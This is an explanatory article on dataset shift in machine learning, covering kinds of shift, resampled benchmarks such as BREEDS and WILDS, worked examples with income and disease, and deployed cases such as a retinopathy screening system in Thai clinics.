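# Does robustness to artificial dataset shifts predict robustness to natural ones?

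## What is a dataset shift, and what makes one artificial?

A dataset shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data on which people later test or use the model. A model that learned to spot pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays may do worse at another hospital, where the machines and patients differ. To find such failures in advance, researchers often create artificial shifts, for example by adding noise or blur to photographs or by keeping some kinds of example out of the training data. Natural shifts come from real differences between hospitals, regions, years or cameras. Much research has tested whether models that hold up under artificial shifts also hold up under natural ones.

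### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

In supervised learning, a developer starts with many examples, each pairing an input x with a label y. The input might be an X-ray, a photograph or a row of census answers, and the label is the right answer for that input, such as "pneumonia", "dog" or "earns more than $50,000". A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels of one set of examples, the training set. A model could do well on these by memorising them, so the developer holds back other examples, the test set, and counts how many the model gets right.

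The test score carries over to new examples under the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that every example, whether in training, testing or later use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of the two. If h is the model and ℓ measures its error on one example, the developer wants to know the expected error over P, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]. With i.i.d. test examples, the average error on the test set approaches R(h) as the set grows. Training relies on the same assumption. As Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021) point out in *SHIFT15M*, fitting a model to past examples is the right goal only if future examples follow the same distribution.

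Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) write in *Shifts* that the i.i.d. assumption pervades all of machine learning but seldom holds in real applications. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected half a dozen names for its failure, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and recommended "dataset shift" for all of them. They define a dataset shift as any case in which P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y), where P is the joint distribution in training and Q is the one in testing or use. Many recent papers call this "distribution shift".

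### Three ways the joint distribution can change

The joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y can be written as either P(x) P(y | x) or P(y) P(x | y). Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. The three basic kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A dog recogniser that learned from photographs has to deal with drawings, but a drawn dog is still a dog.
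- **Label shift:** the proportions of the classes, P(y), change while P(x | y) stays the same. More of a clinic's patients have pneumonia in January than in August, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.
- **Y|X shift:** the probability of a label given the same recorded input changes. Two people with the same schooling, occupation and working hours may earn quite different amounts in California and in Puerto Rico.

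The pneumonia case comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). In this hypothetical example, a clinic trains a model in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the unchanged model flags 5% of patients. Lipton and his co-authors suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare will tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases.

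For example, suppose that a shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 5% of those without. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of having it. When 5% of patients have it, that chance is about 49%. The disease looks the same on X-rays in both cases, but P(y | x) has changed a lot. Strictly by the definitions, then, a label shift usually brings a Y|X shift with it. Label shift still deserves its own name because it is much easier to correct. Someone who can estimate the new class proportions can adjust the model without relearning what the disease looks like.

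Covariate and label shift can also overlap. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both can occur at once when the label follows with certainty from the input. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) attributes the overlap to the usual definition of covariate shift, which allows P(y) and P(x | y) to change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the overlap by limiting each type of shift to one causal direction. They allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the label causes the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

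The terminology is still not settled. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as above and uses "concept shift" for a change in P(y | x). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), an introduction to the field, defines label shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. This second definition describes a Y|X shift instead. P(y) is P(y | x) averaged over the inputs, so it can change under a fixed input distribution only if P(y | x) changes.

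Real shifts also combine these kinds. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it rare for both factors to change together, and considered such cases impossible to solve at the time. A decade later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, treated such mixtures as normal. They expect Y|X shifts especially in tabular data, because tables omit relevant information. For example, two patients with identical medical records may differ in diet, exercise or smoking, and the share of smokers may differ between regions. They expect fewer Y|X shifts in image recognition, because people assign labels by looking at the same picture the model receives.

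Under a pure covariate shift, one model could in principle be right in both places, because the correct answer for each input is the same in both. Under a Y|X shift, the same input may have different correct answers in California and Puerto Rico, so a model that improves in one place may have to get worse in the other. A test that contains only covariate shift doesn't expose developers to this trade-off.

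### Three sources of a shift

Covariate, label and Y|X shift describe what changed. Shifts can also be classified by how the change came about, which is roughly how Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) sort the field's benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models) in *BREEDS*.

One kind of artificial shift is the altered-input shift. Researchers create it by adding grain, blur, simulated fog or compression artefacts to existing test photographs without changing the labels.

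Researchers can also leave every example unchanged and choose which ones go into training and which into testing. This produces a resampled shift. The BREEDS benchmark, for example, merges the fine-grained classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broad ones such as "dog". It then puts some of the original classes into training and others into testing, so a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and be tested on Dalmatians. Liu and colleagues resampled census records from California, drawing 80% of the training data from younger people and reversing the proportions for testing. Altered-input and resampled shifts make up the artificial shifts, which researchers create on purpose.

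Natural shifts come from real differences in place, time, population, equipment or data collection. Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out two causes. The environment may change between training and use, or the training data may have been collected in a biased way, as when social scientists survey students at their own university because they are easy to reach, and rarely reach prisoners.

Biased collection works much like resampling. Deleting prisoners from a dataset may leave the same records as a survey that missed them. A resampled shift could therefore in principle imitate a natural one closely, depending on which examples the researcher leaves out and how many.

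### The dispute over the word "natural"

Researchers draw the line between artificial and natural shifts in different places. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts some strange cases as natural. One is ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs chosen because one particular image-recognition network got them wrong. Images would not be selected that way in ordinary use, and Taori and colleagues do put ImageNet-A in a separate category within natural shifts. BREEDS would also count as natural under this rule, since its images are unmodified.

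Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) object to this in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They judge the realism of the data separately from the realism of the split between training and testing. Training on a few hospitals and testing on another is realistic, because developers of medical models can collect data from only a few hospitals and hope to sell to many. Training a pedestrian detector entirely on daytime photographs and testing it at night is unrealistic even if every photograph is genuine, because any sensible developer would also train on photographs taken at night. They place BREEDS, whose own paper describes its method as a way to "synthesize realistic distribution shifts", among benchmarks with real data whose shifts might never arise in use.

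Researchers classify DeepFashion Remixed in different ways. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built it for *The Many Faces of Robustness* by sorting an existing collection of clothing photographs according to the stored descriptions of each image. The training set contains only items shown at medium scale, with medium occlusion, from the side or back, and without zoom. Eight test sets each change one of those attributes. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a "real-world" shift because everyday camera use varies in these ways, and the survey *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) uses the same label. Koh and colleagues list it with BREEDS, among shifts that come from constrained splits. If Koh and colleagues are right, a study that compares models on artificially blurred photographs and on DeepFashion Remixed has compared two artificial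 shifts and provides no evidence about natural ones.

Splitting a dataset on stored attributes does not by itself determine whether a shift is artificial, though. The same paper by Hendrycks and colleagues introduced StreetView StoreFronts, a set of shop-front images that they also split this way. The training images come from North America in 2019 and one type of camera, and the test sets change the country, the year or the camera. Koh and colleagues call those shifts realistic. The procedure is the same in both datasets, but a company could easily have a model trained on North American images and customers in France, whereas it is hard to see how anyone would end up with a training set that contains no clothes shown from the front.

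Other datasets sit closer to the line:

- ObjectNet is a set of newly taken photographs of household objects. Taori and colleagues count it as natural. Koh and colleagues put it with the constrained splits, because the photographers worked from a few prescribed viewpoints.
- The weather data of Malinin and colleagues come from a working forecast service, but the standard split trains on tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April and tests on snowy and polar ones between mid-May and early July. The differences are real, and the makers chose a large one deliberately.
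- Kimura and colleagues offer ten years of data from a fashion website as natural shifts, and styles on the site did drift from year to year. Their software also lets users set the size of a shift by hand, which makes that version a resampled one.
- Liu and colleagues call their split by age "synthetic", although they altered no record. Under the pixel rule it would be natural.

The pixel rule seems less useful for prediction than Koh's criterion. A developer wants to know how a model will do under conditions that will actually come up, and unaltered photographs in an implausible split are little help with that. Koh's criterion is more relevant because it depends on whether a shift is plausible, though applying it takes more judgement and experts in an application may disagree.

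### Why anyone would rely on artificial tests

Artificial tests are easy to make, and they isolate one factor at a time. Anyone can add a known amount of noise to a photograph. A resampled benchmark such as BREEDS needs no new data, and its makers know exactly what differs between training and testing. Natural test sets rarely isolate a single factor. Data from a new hospital may differ in patients, scanners and diagnostic habits all at once, and if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell which difference caused the drop.

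Natural data are also expensive, and sometimes impossible to share. Koh and colleagues mention how difficult it is to collect patient data from several hospitals and survey data from new countries. The StreetView StoreFronts dataset never became public, and even its makers could not test all the methods they had planned to compare, because a rule limited each copy of the data to 30 days.

The most serious problem is that natural test data often arrive too late. The clinic in the pneumonia example cannot test its model on January's patients until January, when the model is already in use. Taori and colleagues hope for evaluations that show how a system will behave before it is deployed on users its mistakes may harm, and they ask whether synthetic tests could stand in for natural data, which are hard to collect. If artificial tests predict natural robustness, a developer can use them to choose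 the better model before anybody depends on it. Otherwise, the tests may lead the developer to trust the worse one.

Taori and colleagues reported that current measures of robustness to synthetic shifts were "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural ones. The synthetic shifts they tested were all altered images, and they did not test resampled shifts as a substitute for natural ones. Kimura and colleagues overstated this finding when they justified their dataset by citing it as evidence that robustness to artificial shifts has no correlation with robustness to natural ones.

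## How do benchmarks create a shift by resampling one dataset?

Researchers have several methods of choosing training and test examples from a dataset, and a single formula describes them all. The formula also shows whether a method produces a covariate shift, a label shift or a Y|X shift.

### The weighting formula

Let p(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and labels in the original dataset. The researcher gives each example a weight w(x, y) of zero or more, then draws examples with probability proportional to their weights. An example with weight 2 comes up twice as often as one with weight 1, and an example with weight 0 never comes up. The selected examples follow the distribution

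p_w(x, y) = w(x, y) p(x, y) / E[w(x, y)],

where E[w(x, y)] is the mean weight over the original dataset. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Throwing examples away works too. If a researcher keeps each example with some probability and discards it otherwise, those probabilities are the weights.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) uses the same relation in reverse, to correct a dataset collected in a biased way. If every example had a nonzero chance of being selected and the researcher knows those chances, then weighting each collected example by the overall chance of selection divided by its own chance restores the original distribution exactly. These weights are the inverse of the ones that would create the shift.

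Dividing p_w(x, y) by the new probability of x gives the probability of a label given the input after resampling:

p_w(y | x) = w(x, y) p(y | x) / Σ w(x, y′) p(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. The result depends on what the researcher bases the weights on:

- Weights on inputs alone, w(x, y) = a(x), give a covariate shift. The factor a(x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels, and p_w(y | x) = p(y | x).
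- Weights on labels alone, w(x, y) = b(y), give a label shift. All examples of a class have the same weight, so the mix of inputs within the class stays as it was, and p_w(x | y) = p(x | y). As in the pneumonia example, the probability of a label given the input does usually change. It becomes proportional to b(y) p(y | x).
- Weights on inputs and labels together can change p(y | x), p(x | y) or both.

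The shifts that weights on both inputs and labels can create depend on the form of the weights. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, studies weights of the form a(x) b(y). The factor a(x) cancels again, so the odds of one class against another change by the same factor at every input. Tasche shows that, with two classes, such weights cannot change the link between inputs and labels while keeping both the distribution of inputs and the class proportions fixed. Doing so requires weights that favour particular combinations of input and label. *How to be fair?* (2024) analyses selection that depends only on a person's group and label. Within a group, the odds of the label change by the same factor for everyone, but this factor can differ between groups.

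### An example with age and income

Suppose half the people in a dataset are young and half are old, and 20% of the young and 60% of the old have a high income. A model whose only input is age predicts low income for the young and high income for the old. Its predictions are correct for 80% of the young and 60% of the old, or 70% of people overall.

A researcher now resamples the dataset by age. The training set is 80% young, so the rule's accuracy on it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. The test set is 80% old, so accuracy falls to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%.

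Accuracy fell by 12 points because the test set has more of the people whose income is hard to guess. No model could do better on it with age alone, since 60% of the old people in the test set still have a high income and "high" is still the best guess for them.

No reweighting by age can move the rule's accuracy outside the range of 60% to 80%, because that accuracy is always a weighted average of 80% for the young and 60% for the old.

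In another region, only 30% of old people have a high income. If 80% of people there are old, the rule's accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. This time the rule itself no longer fits, because guessing "low" for everyone would be right for 72% of people, 32 points more than the rule. A researcher who had tested every possible mix of ages in the original dataset would have expected an accuracy of at least 60%.

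Resampling could have matched the second region, but only with weights that depend on both age and income. Among the old, the researcher would keep all the low earners and two out of every seven high earners. Of 100 old people, that leaves 40 low earners and about 17 high earners, so 30% have a high income. The formula allows such weights, but the researcher would need income figures from the second region to know that two in seven is the right number.

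Weights can also change p(y | x) when the researcher never looks at the label. Suppose the file records who has retired, but the model does not receive that column. Oversampling retired people lowers the share of high earners among the old, because retired people tend to earn less than working people of the same age. In general, if the weights depend on a variable u that the model does not receive, the effective weight w(x, y) is the average of w(u) over all examples with that input and label. It varies with y whenever u provides information about the label that x does not. Selection into real datasets can also depend on variables the model does not receive. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) separates the variables that determine who enters a dataset, such as income, education and disability status, from the features a model uses.

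Resampling a dataset by a single column guarantees a covariate shift only if the model also receives that column or it can be determined from the other columns the model receives.

### What reweighting cannot produce

If p(x, y) is zero, p_w(x, y) is also zero, whatever the weight. Resampling a collection of photographs with no night scenes cannot produce a test set that has them. Tasche therefore assumes that every kind of example possible in the new distribution was also possible in the old one.

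Researchers can still test a model on a group absent from its training data by giving that group zero weight in training and positive weight in testing. For example, they might use a dataset's pictures of Dalmatians only for testing. The training and test sets are then both reweightings of the whole dataset, but the test set is not a reweighting of the training set, which contains no Dalmatians.

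Rare examples cause problems even before the weights reach any strict limit. Suppose 100 people in a file of 10,000 are over 90, and a researcher wants a test set of 1,000 people in which 80% are over 90. The researcher has to draw 800 times from the same 100 people, so each appears about eight times and the result depends mostly on those 100 people. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, warn of the same problem when researchers estimate a model's error by weighting the original examples instead of redrawing them. Very large weights can make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next.

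### Changing group proportions

Many datasets divide their examples into groups, such as regions, demographic groups or combinations of a label and some other attribute. Koh and colleagues write such a dataset as a mixture. If P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, the training distribution is Σ α_g P_g and the test distribution is Σ β_g P_g, where α_g and β_g are group g's shares of the training and test distributions. A researcher can turn the training distribution into the test distribution by giving each example in group g the weight β_g / α_g. For example, a group grows from 10% to 40% of the data if its examples get weight 4 and all other examples get weight 2/3.

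The examples within each group stay the same, so a model's accuracy under any new proportions is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by those proportions. Benchmarks report worst-group accuracy because the average can never fall below it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that minimising the error under the worst possible mix of groups is equivalent to minimising the error on the worst group. In the income example, worst-group accuracy is 60%, so the rule is at least 60% accurate on any mix of the young and old people in the original dataset. Its accuracy can be lower in the second region, where old people have different incomes and the rule is right for only 30% of them.

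Researchers often leave the group imbalance in the training data unchanged and score each group separately. Yang and colleagues list the group sizes in twelve benchmark datasets. In the training set of Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, the largest group has 73% of the 4,795 images and the smallest has 56 images. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smallest group has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Yang and colleagues describe all twelve datasets as real-world. But Koh and colleagues list Waterbirds among the benchmarks that alter image backgrounds, so the dataset combines an altered-input shift with a change in group proportions.

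If the groups are the classes themselves, changing their proportions gives a label shift, for which researchers have separate sampling protocols.

### Tying, thinning and dropping attributes

Some benchmarks describe every picture by a list of attributes, such as shape, colour and size, and use one of them as the label. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) assume in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* that pictures with the same attributes have the same distribution in training and testing, so only the frequency of each combination of attributes changes. Each picture's resampling weight is therefore its combination's new share of the dataset divided by its old share.

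Wiles and colleagues make every combination equally common in the test set and skew the training set in one of three ways. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adopts these designs and combines them. One of its datasets is dSprites, which consists of simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts, and the model has to name the shape. The original drawings are grey, so Jeon and colleagues first coloured the shapes red, yellow or blue and the backgrounds orange, green or purple. With three sizes as well, there are 81 combinations of shape, shape colour, background colour and size.

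- To tie an attribute to the label, they make nearly all training squares red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue. In 1% of the training images the pattern does not hold. This creates a spurious correlation. A model that looked only at colour would get 99% of the training images right but only a third of the test images, where every shape is equally likely to have each colour.
- To make an attribute value rare, they include many yellow and blue shapes but very few red ones. Wiles and colleagues call this "low-data drift".
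- To drop an attribute value, they leave out all blue shapes, so blue is new to the model in testing. Wiles and colleagues, who call this "unseen data shift", require at least two values to remain in training. Otherwise the model would have no chance to learn that colour does not matter.

The combined designs apply a different type of skew to each attribute. For instance, object colour is correlated with shape, and the training set lacks purple backgrounds. The three types of skew can be combined in four ways, three with two types and one with all three. Jeon and colleagues vary three attributes in each of five datasets, which allows nine single skews, eighteen pairs and six triples, or 33 training sets per dataset.

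Tying colour to shape in dSprites changes the probability of "heart" given the colour blue, but not given the whole picture. The weights depend on input and label together, which by the weighting formula suggests a Y|X shift. But each picture shows its shape clearly, so the probability of "heart" given a picture of a heart is 1, and no positive weight can change it. A model that uses shape can therefore be right about every picture in both sets. The income example has no such reliable feature, because age never determines the answer. A good score on a spurious-correlation benchmark with clear pictures thus shows that a model ignored a misleading feature, but not how it performs when the right answers change.

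Wiles and colleagues argue that their three skews together can describe any shift in the label and one other attribute. This is true of shifts in how often each label and attribute value occur together, but the scheme excludes all other shifts because it assumes that pictures with the same attributes come from the same distribution in training and testing. If a new camera makes red objects look orange, red squares no longer look the way they did in training, and reweighting the old photographs cannot produce the new ones. The scheme can include the camera only if the researcher recorded it as an attribute and the dataset already has pictures from it.

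Balancing attributes also uses up data quickly. Jeon and colleagues report that a shortage of images with some combinations of attributes limited their training sets. For CelebA, they trained on 224 to 227 faces in each setting. For DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, they tested on only 80 images, so each misclassified image lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. They also note that they could not balance attributes they did not control. If a researcher selects older women and younger men to tie age to gender, the two groups may also differ in skin tone. This is much less of a problem with drawings, because researchers can control every property of the picture.

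Jeon and colleagues also tested on three datasets with shifts that already existed, among hospitals, animal-monitoring cameras and satellite images.

### Holding out subclasses

BREEDS drops whole kinds of object from training. Santurkar and colleagues needed broad classes made up of narrower ones, and ImageNet's labels already belong to such a hierarchy, called WordNet. However, WordNet arranges words by meaning, so it groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings" though they look nothing alike. Its branch for dogs is also 25 times as large as its branch for cats. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand to group things that look similar and to make classes at the same level about equally specific.

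They then picked a level of the hierarchy, took the broad classes at that level and drew the same number of original ImageNet classes for each. Finally, they divided the original classes within each broad class at random into a training set and a test set. They made four tasks in this way:

| Task | Broad classes | Original classes in each | Examples of broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
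| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

Each weight in the formula is either zero or a constant, depending on the original class. The model never receives that class as a label, but the class is visible in the picture, so this is again a covariate shift.

In the income example, accuracy fell because the test set contained harder cases. BREEDS divides the subclasses randomly, so neither side should be harder on average, and a drop in accuracy comes mostly from unfamiliar kinds of object. To check that the task made sense to people, Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators training images from two unnamed broad classes and asked them to sort test images into the two groups. The annotators did only slightly worse on unfamiliar subclasses than on familiar ones, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within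 the margin of error.

Accuracy fell by more than 30% on unfamiliar subclasses in most cases. The models that were most accurate on familiar subclasses tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Retraining a model's last layer on the unfamiliar subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make models less sensitive to corrupted images. Many gave small improvements on BREEDS, while sometimes lowering standard accuracy. This is some evidence that robustness carries over from altered-input shifts to resampled ones, but both kinds are artificial.

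### Setting the size of a shift with exponential weights

The designs so far set the size of a shift by choosing shares, such as 80% young. Exponential weights offer a more general control. The researcher gives each example a score s(x, y) and uses the weight

w(x, y) = exp(τ s(x, y)),

where τ sets the strength. At τ = 0 every weight is 1 and nothing changes. As τ grows, examples with high scores take up more and more of the sample. No weight ever reaches zero, so every example keeps some chance of selection.

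Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, use such weights to make training material for a model that makes predictions from tables. The model learns from synthetic tables, and in half of the training tasks the rows come from several related populations. Some of these populations are reweighted versions of a common source, which Li and colleagues make as follows:

- For a label shift, they give each class a random score.
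- For a covariate shift, they pick a random point among the possible feature values and score each row by minus its distance from that point. Rows near the point become more common.
- For what they call a conditional shift, they pick a separate point for each class and rescale the weights within each class. The class proportions stay the same, but p(x | y) changes, and so does p(y | x).

To make the three comparable, Li and colleagues adjust τ until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one is 0.1. This divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the old one by averaging log(p_w / p) over the new distribution. For two equally common classes, a divergence of 0.1 means a change from 50/50 to about 72/28.

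Shifts of the same size can lower accuracy by different amounts, as the income example shows. Raising the share of old people from 50% to 72% is a shift of 0.1, and it lowers the rule's accuracy from 70% to about 66%. If half the people are still old but the share of high earners among old people falls from 60% to 30%, the shift is slightly smaller, at about 0.09, but accuracy falls to 55%. A model that stays accurate under a covariate shift may therefore fail under a Y|X shift of the same size.

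Thams and colleagues use a related kind of exponential weight to search for the shift that would most reduce a given model's performance. Their example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test's result. The order helps predict disease because doctors tend to test people who seem ill. Two numbers raise or lower the odds of testing, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. Without limits on these numbers, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

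Other unrealistic shifts are harder to notice than that one. For example, a researcher could change how often sick and healthy patients get tested while keeping the mix of ages fixed within each combination of disease and testing status. This would also change the overall age distribution, but Thams and colleagues point out that a real change in testing policy should not affect patients' ages. The mathematics works equally well for plausible and implausible weights, so the researcher needs outside knowledge of what causes what to tell them apart.

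### A current use in self-driving research

Resampling is still a common way to build benchmarks. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trajectory prediction, which means forecasting how vehicles and other road users will move. It starts from about 45,000 traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One function describes each scene, for example with a score for how dangerous it is, and another uses that description to choose which scenes to hold out for testing. A researcher can replace either function without changing the other.

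They built three benchmarks:

- EgoSafeShift scores each scene by its safety relevance to the self-driving car and holds out the top 15%.
- Environments turns each road map into a network, groups similar networks and holds out the groups that stand out most clearly from the rest. These turn out to be mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.
- BackgroundAgents counts the road users who have no influence on the car and holds out the 15% of scenes with the most. It then deletes those road users from the test scenes, which makes it partly an altered-input shift.

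Navarro and colleagues trained five models, one of which uses only the car's own past movement. They measured the distance between the car's true final position and the closest of six forecasts. When they split the scenes at random, this error was on average 0.6% higher in testing than in validation. It rose by 11% on EgoSafeShift, 13% on Environments and 21% on BackgroundAgents.

The rate of predicted collisions rose by 26% on EgoSafeShift but fell by 5% on Environments and 22% on BackgroundAgents. A model's rank depended on the measure. AutoBot, the smallest of the four models that use the map and other traffic, lost the most performance under the shifts overall, but it had the lowest collision rate in all three shifted test sets.

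As in the income example, some of the increase in error may come from harder scenes, because a dangerous scene is hard to predict even for a model trained on many of them. The simple model gives a rough check, because it doesn't rely on familiarity with roads or traffic. Its error rose by only 3% on EgoSafeShift, while the errors of the other four rose by 8% to 21%. On Environments its error fell by 5%, while the others' errors rose by 8% to 37%. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains much of the other models' increase in error, especially on Environments. A more direct check would be to train the same four models on a random sample that includes dangerous scenes and unusual roads, and test them on the held-out scenes.

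## How do shifts in deployed systems differ from resampled ones?

When researchers resample a dataset, they decide what changes and by how much. When a hospital buys a model from elsewhere or keeps one running for ten years, several things usually change together without anyone choosing them, and some go unrecorded. New equipment may produce inputs unlike any in the original data. The shift may also keep growing, and people's use of the system may add to it.

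Much of the evidence comes from the WILDS datasets of Koh and colleagues. They trained the models themselves, so their results come from simulated deployment on real data.

### Several factors change at once

The WILDS dataset FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Koh and colleagues trained a model on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. The model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas but only 32.8% accurate in Africa, its worst region (32.3% in their main table). When they included some of the later images in training, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%.

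The gap between regions appeared only when the model was tested on images from later years. Resampling the older images by region would therefore have shown little effect.

Koh and colleagues saw something similar in PovertyMap, where a model estimates household wealth from satellite images. The gap in reliability between its estimates for urban and rural areas widened in countries that weren't in the training data. Shifts don't always compound like this. With Amazon product reviews, accuracy varied between users by about the same amount whether or not the model had been trained on their reviews.

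The factors can be hard to separate in medical scans. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from three French cities and one Dutch one. Its score, which measured how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts, fell from 67.6 to 55.8 out of 100 on scans from Lausanne and, in a separate comparison, from 68.5 to 49.3 on scans from Ljubljana. The Lausanne scans came from a different scanner model, had a different resolution, and were marked by only two experts, compared with seven for each French scan.

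### Unrecorded causes change the right answer

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) studies hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the label. For example, a US state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps, but a model that predicts food stamp use from household data doesn't receive those policies as an input.

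If u is the hidden variable, the probability of a label given the recorded input is an average over its possible values:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x).

A change in the distribution of u can therefore change P(y | x) even if P(y | x, u) is the same everywhere, just as resampling by retirement did in the income example.

Suppose medical records show whether a patient has a chronic cough but not whether they smoke. In every region, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a cough. Among people with a cough, 40% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers have lung disease. In a region where 20% of people smoke, 32% of people have a cough, and 25% of those have lung disease. In a region where 60% smoke, 56% have a cough, and about 36% of those have lung disease. The difference in smoking rates changes both how common a cough is (a covariate change) and how often people with a cough have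 lung disease (a Y|X shift), although neither smokers nor non-smokers differ between the regions.

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden confounders in eight tabular datasets, including records of food stamps, income and hospital readmission. In all eight, they found shifts in the inputs, in the labels and in the relationship between the two (Y|X shift), which they took as a sign of hidden confounding. This evidence is indirect, because separate causes could have changed the inputs and the labels independently. Some of their estimates of Y|X shift are also too large to be right. For food stamps, they estimate that the label provides about 2.1 units of information about where a household lives, beyond what the inputs provide, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit. They show mathematically that a hidden confounder can cause all these shifts together, but how often this happens in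 practice remains uncertain.

A study of a cargo ship gives more direct evidence that unrecorded causes matter. Malinin and colleagues used four years of measurements to predict the ship's engine power from its speed, its load and the weather. Marine growth on the hull gradually changes how much power the ship needs. The records include the time since the last cleaning, but growth doesn't build up at a predictable rate. The records also leave out water temperature and salinity.

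Malinin and colleagues split the records by wind speed and date. A neural network's typical error rose 53%, from 1,296 kilowatts under familiar conditions to 1,985 under the shifted ones. They then kept the inputs and the split but replaced the measured power with the output of a physics model that uses only the recorded inputs. With these replacements, the error rose just 3%, from 1,084 to 1,116 kilowatts.

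With the simulated labels, the relationship between inputs and power was the same on both sides of the split, so the shift was purely a covariate shift. The comparison suggests that most of the extra error on the real ship came from causes missing from the records. Some of it may instead be due to the physics model being simpler than a real ship, and so perhaps easier to predict under unfamiliar conditions.

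### New places and equipment bring new inputs

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a photograph when an animal passes. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS has about 203,000 photographs of 182 species from 323 cameras. The cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and which animals are common nearby. Koh and colleagues measured a model's performance with macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. The score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones.

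The Camelyon17 dataset contains small image patches from slides of lymph node tissue. A model trained to detect tumours in them was 93.2% accurate on patches from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on patches from a new hospital. Earlier work on similar datasets suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. But there is only one test hospital, so the drop at another could be much larger or smaller. The comparison also can't rule out that this hospital's slides are simply harder.

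Koh and colleagues could check for this with some of their other datasets. In GlobalWheat, a model finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields, which is harder where the plants stand closer together. They therefore tested two models on fields from the same new countries. The model that had also trained on some photographs from those countries was 63.3% accurate, compared with 49.6% for the other. The difference must come from unfamiliarity, because both models were tested under the same conditions.

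The best-documented case of a deployed system involves diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying out a Google screening system for the disease (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The developers had trained the system on retinal scans from the United States and India, according to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020). *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that it was more than 90% accurate.

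The developers designed the system to reject images below a certain quality. Nurses in Thailand often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team later changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at these images first and decided whether the patient needed a visit.

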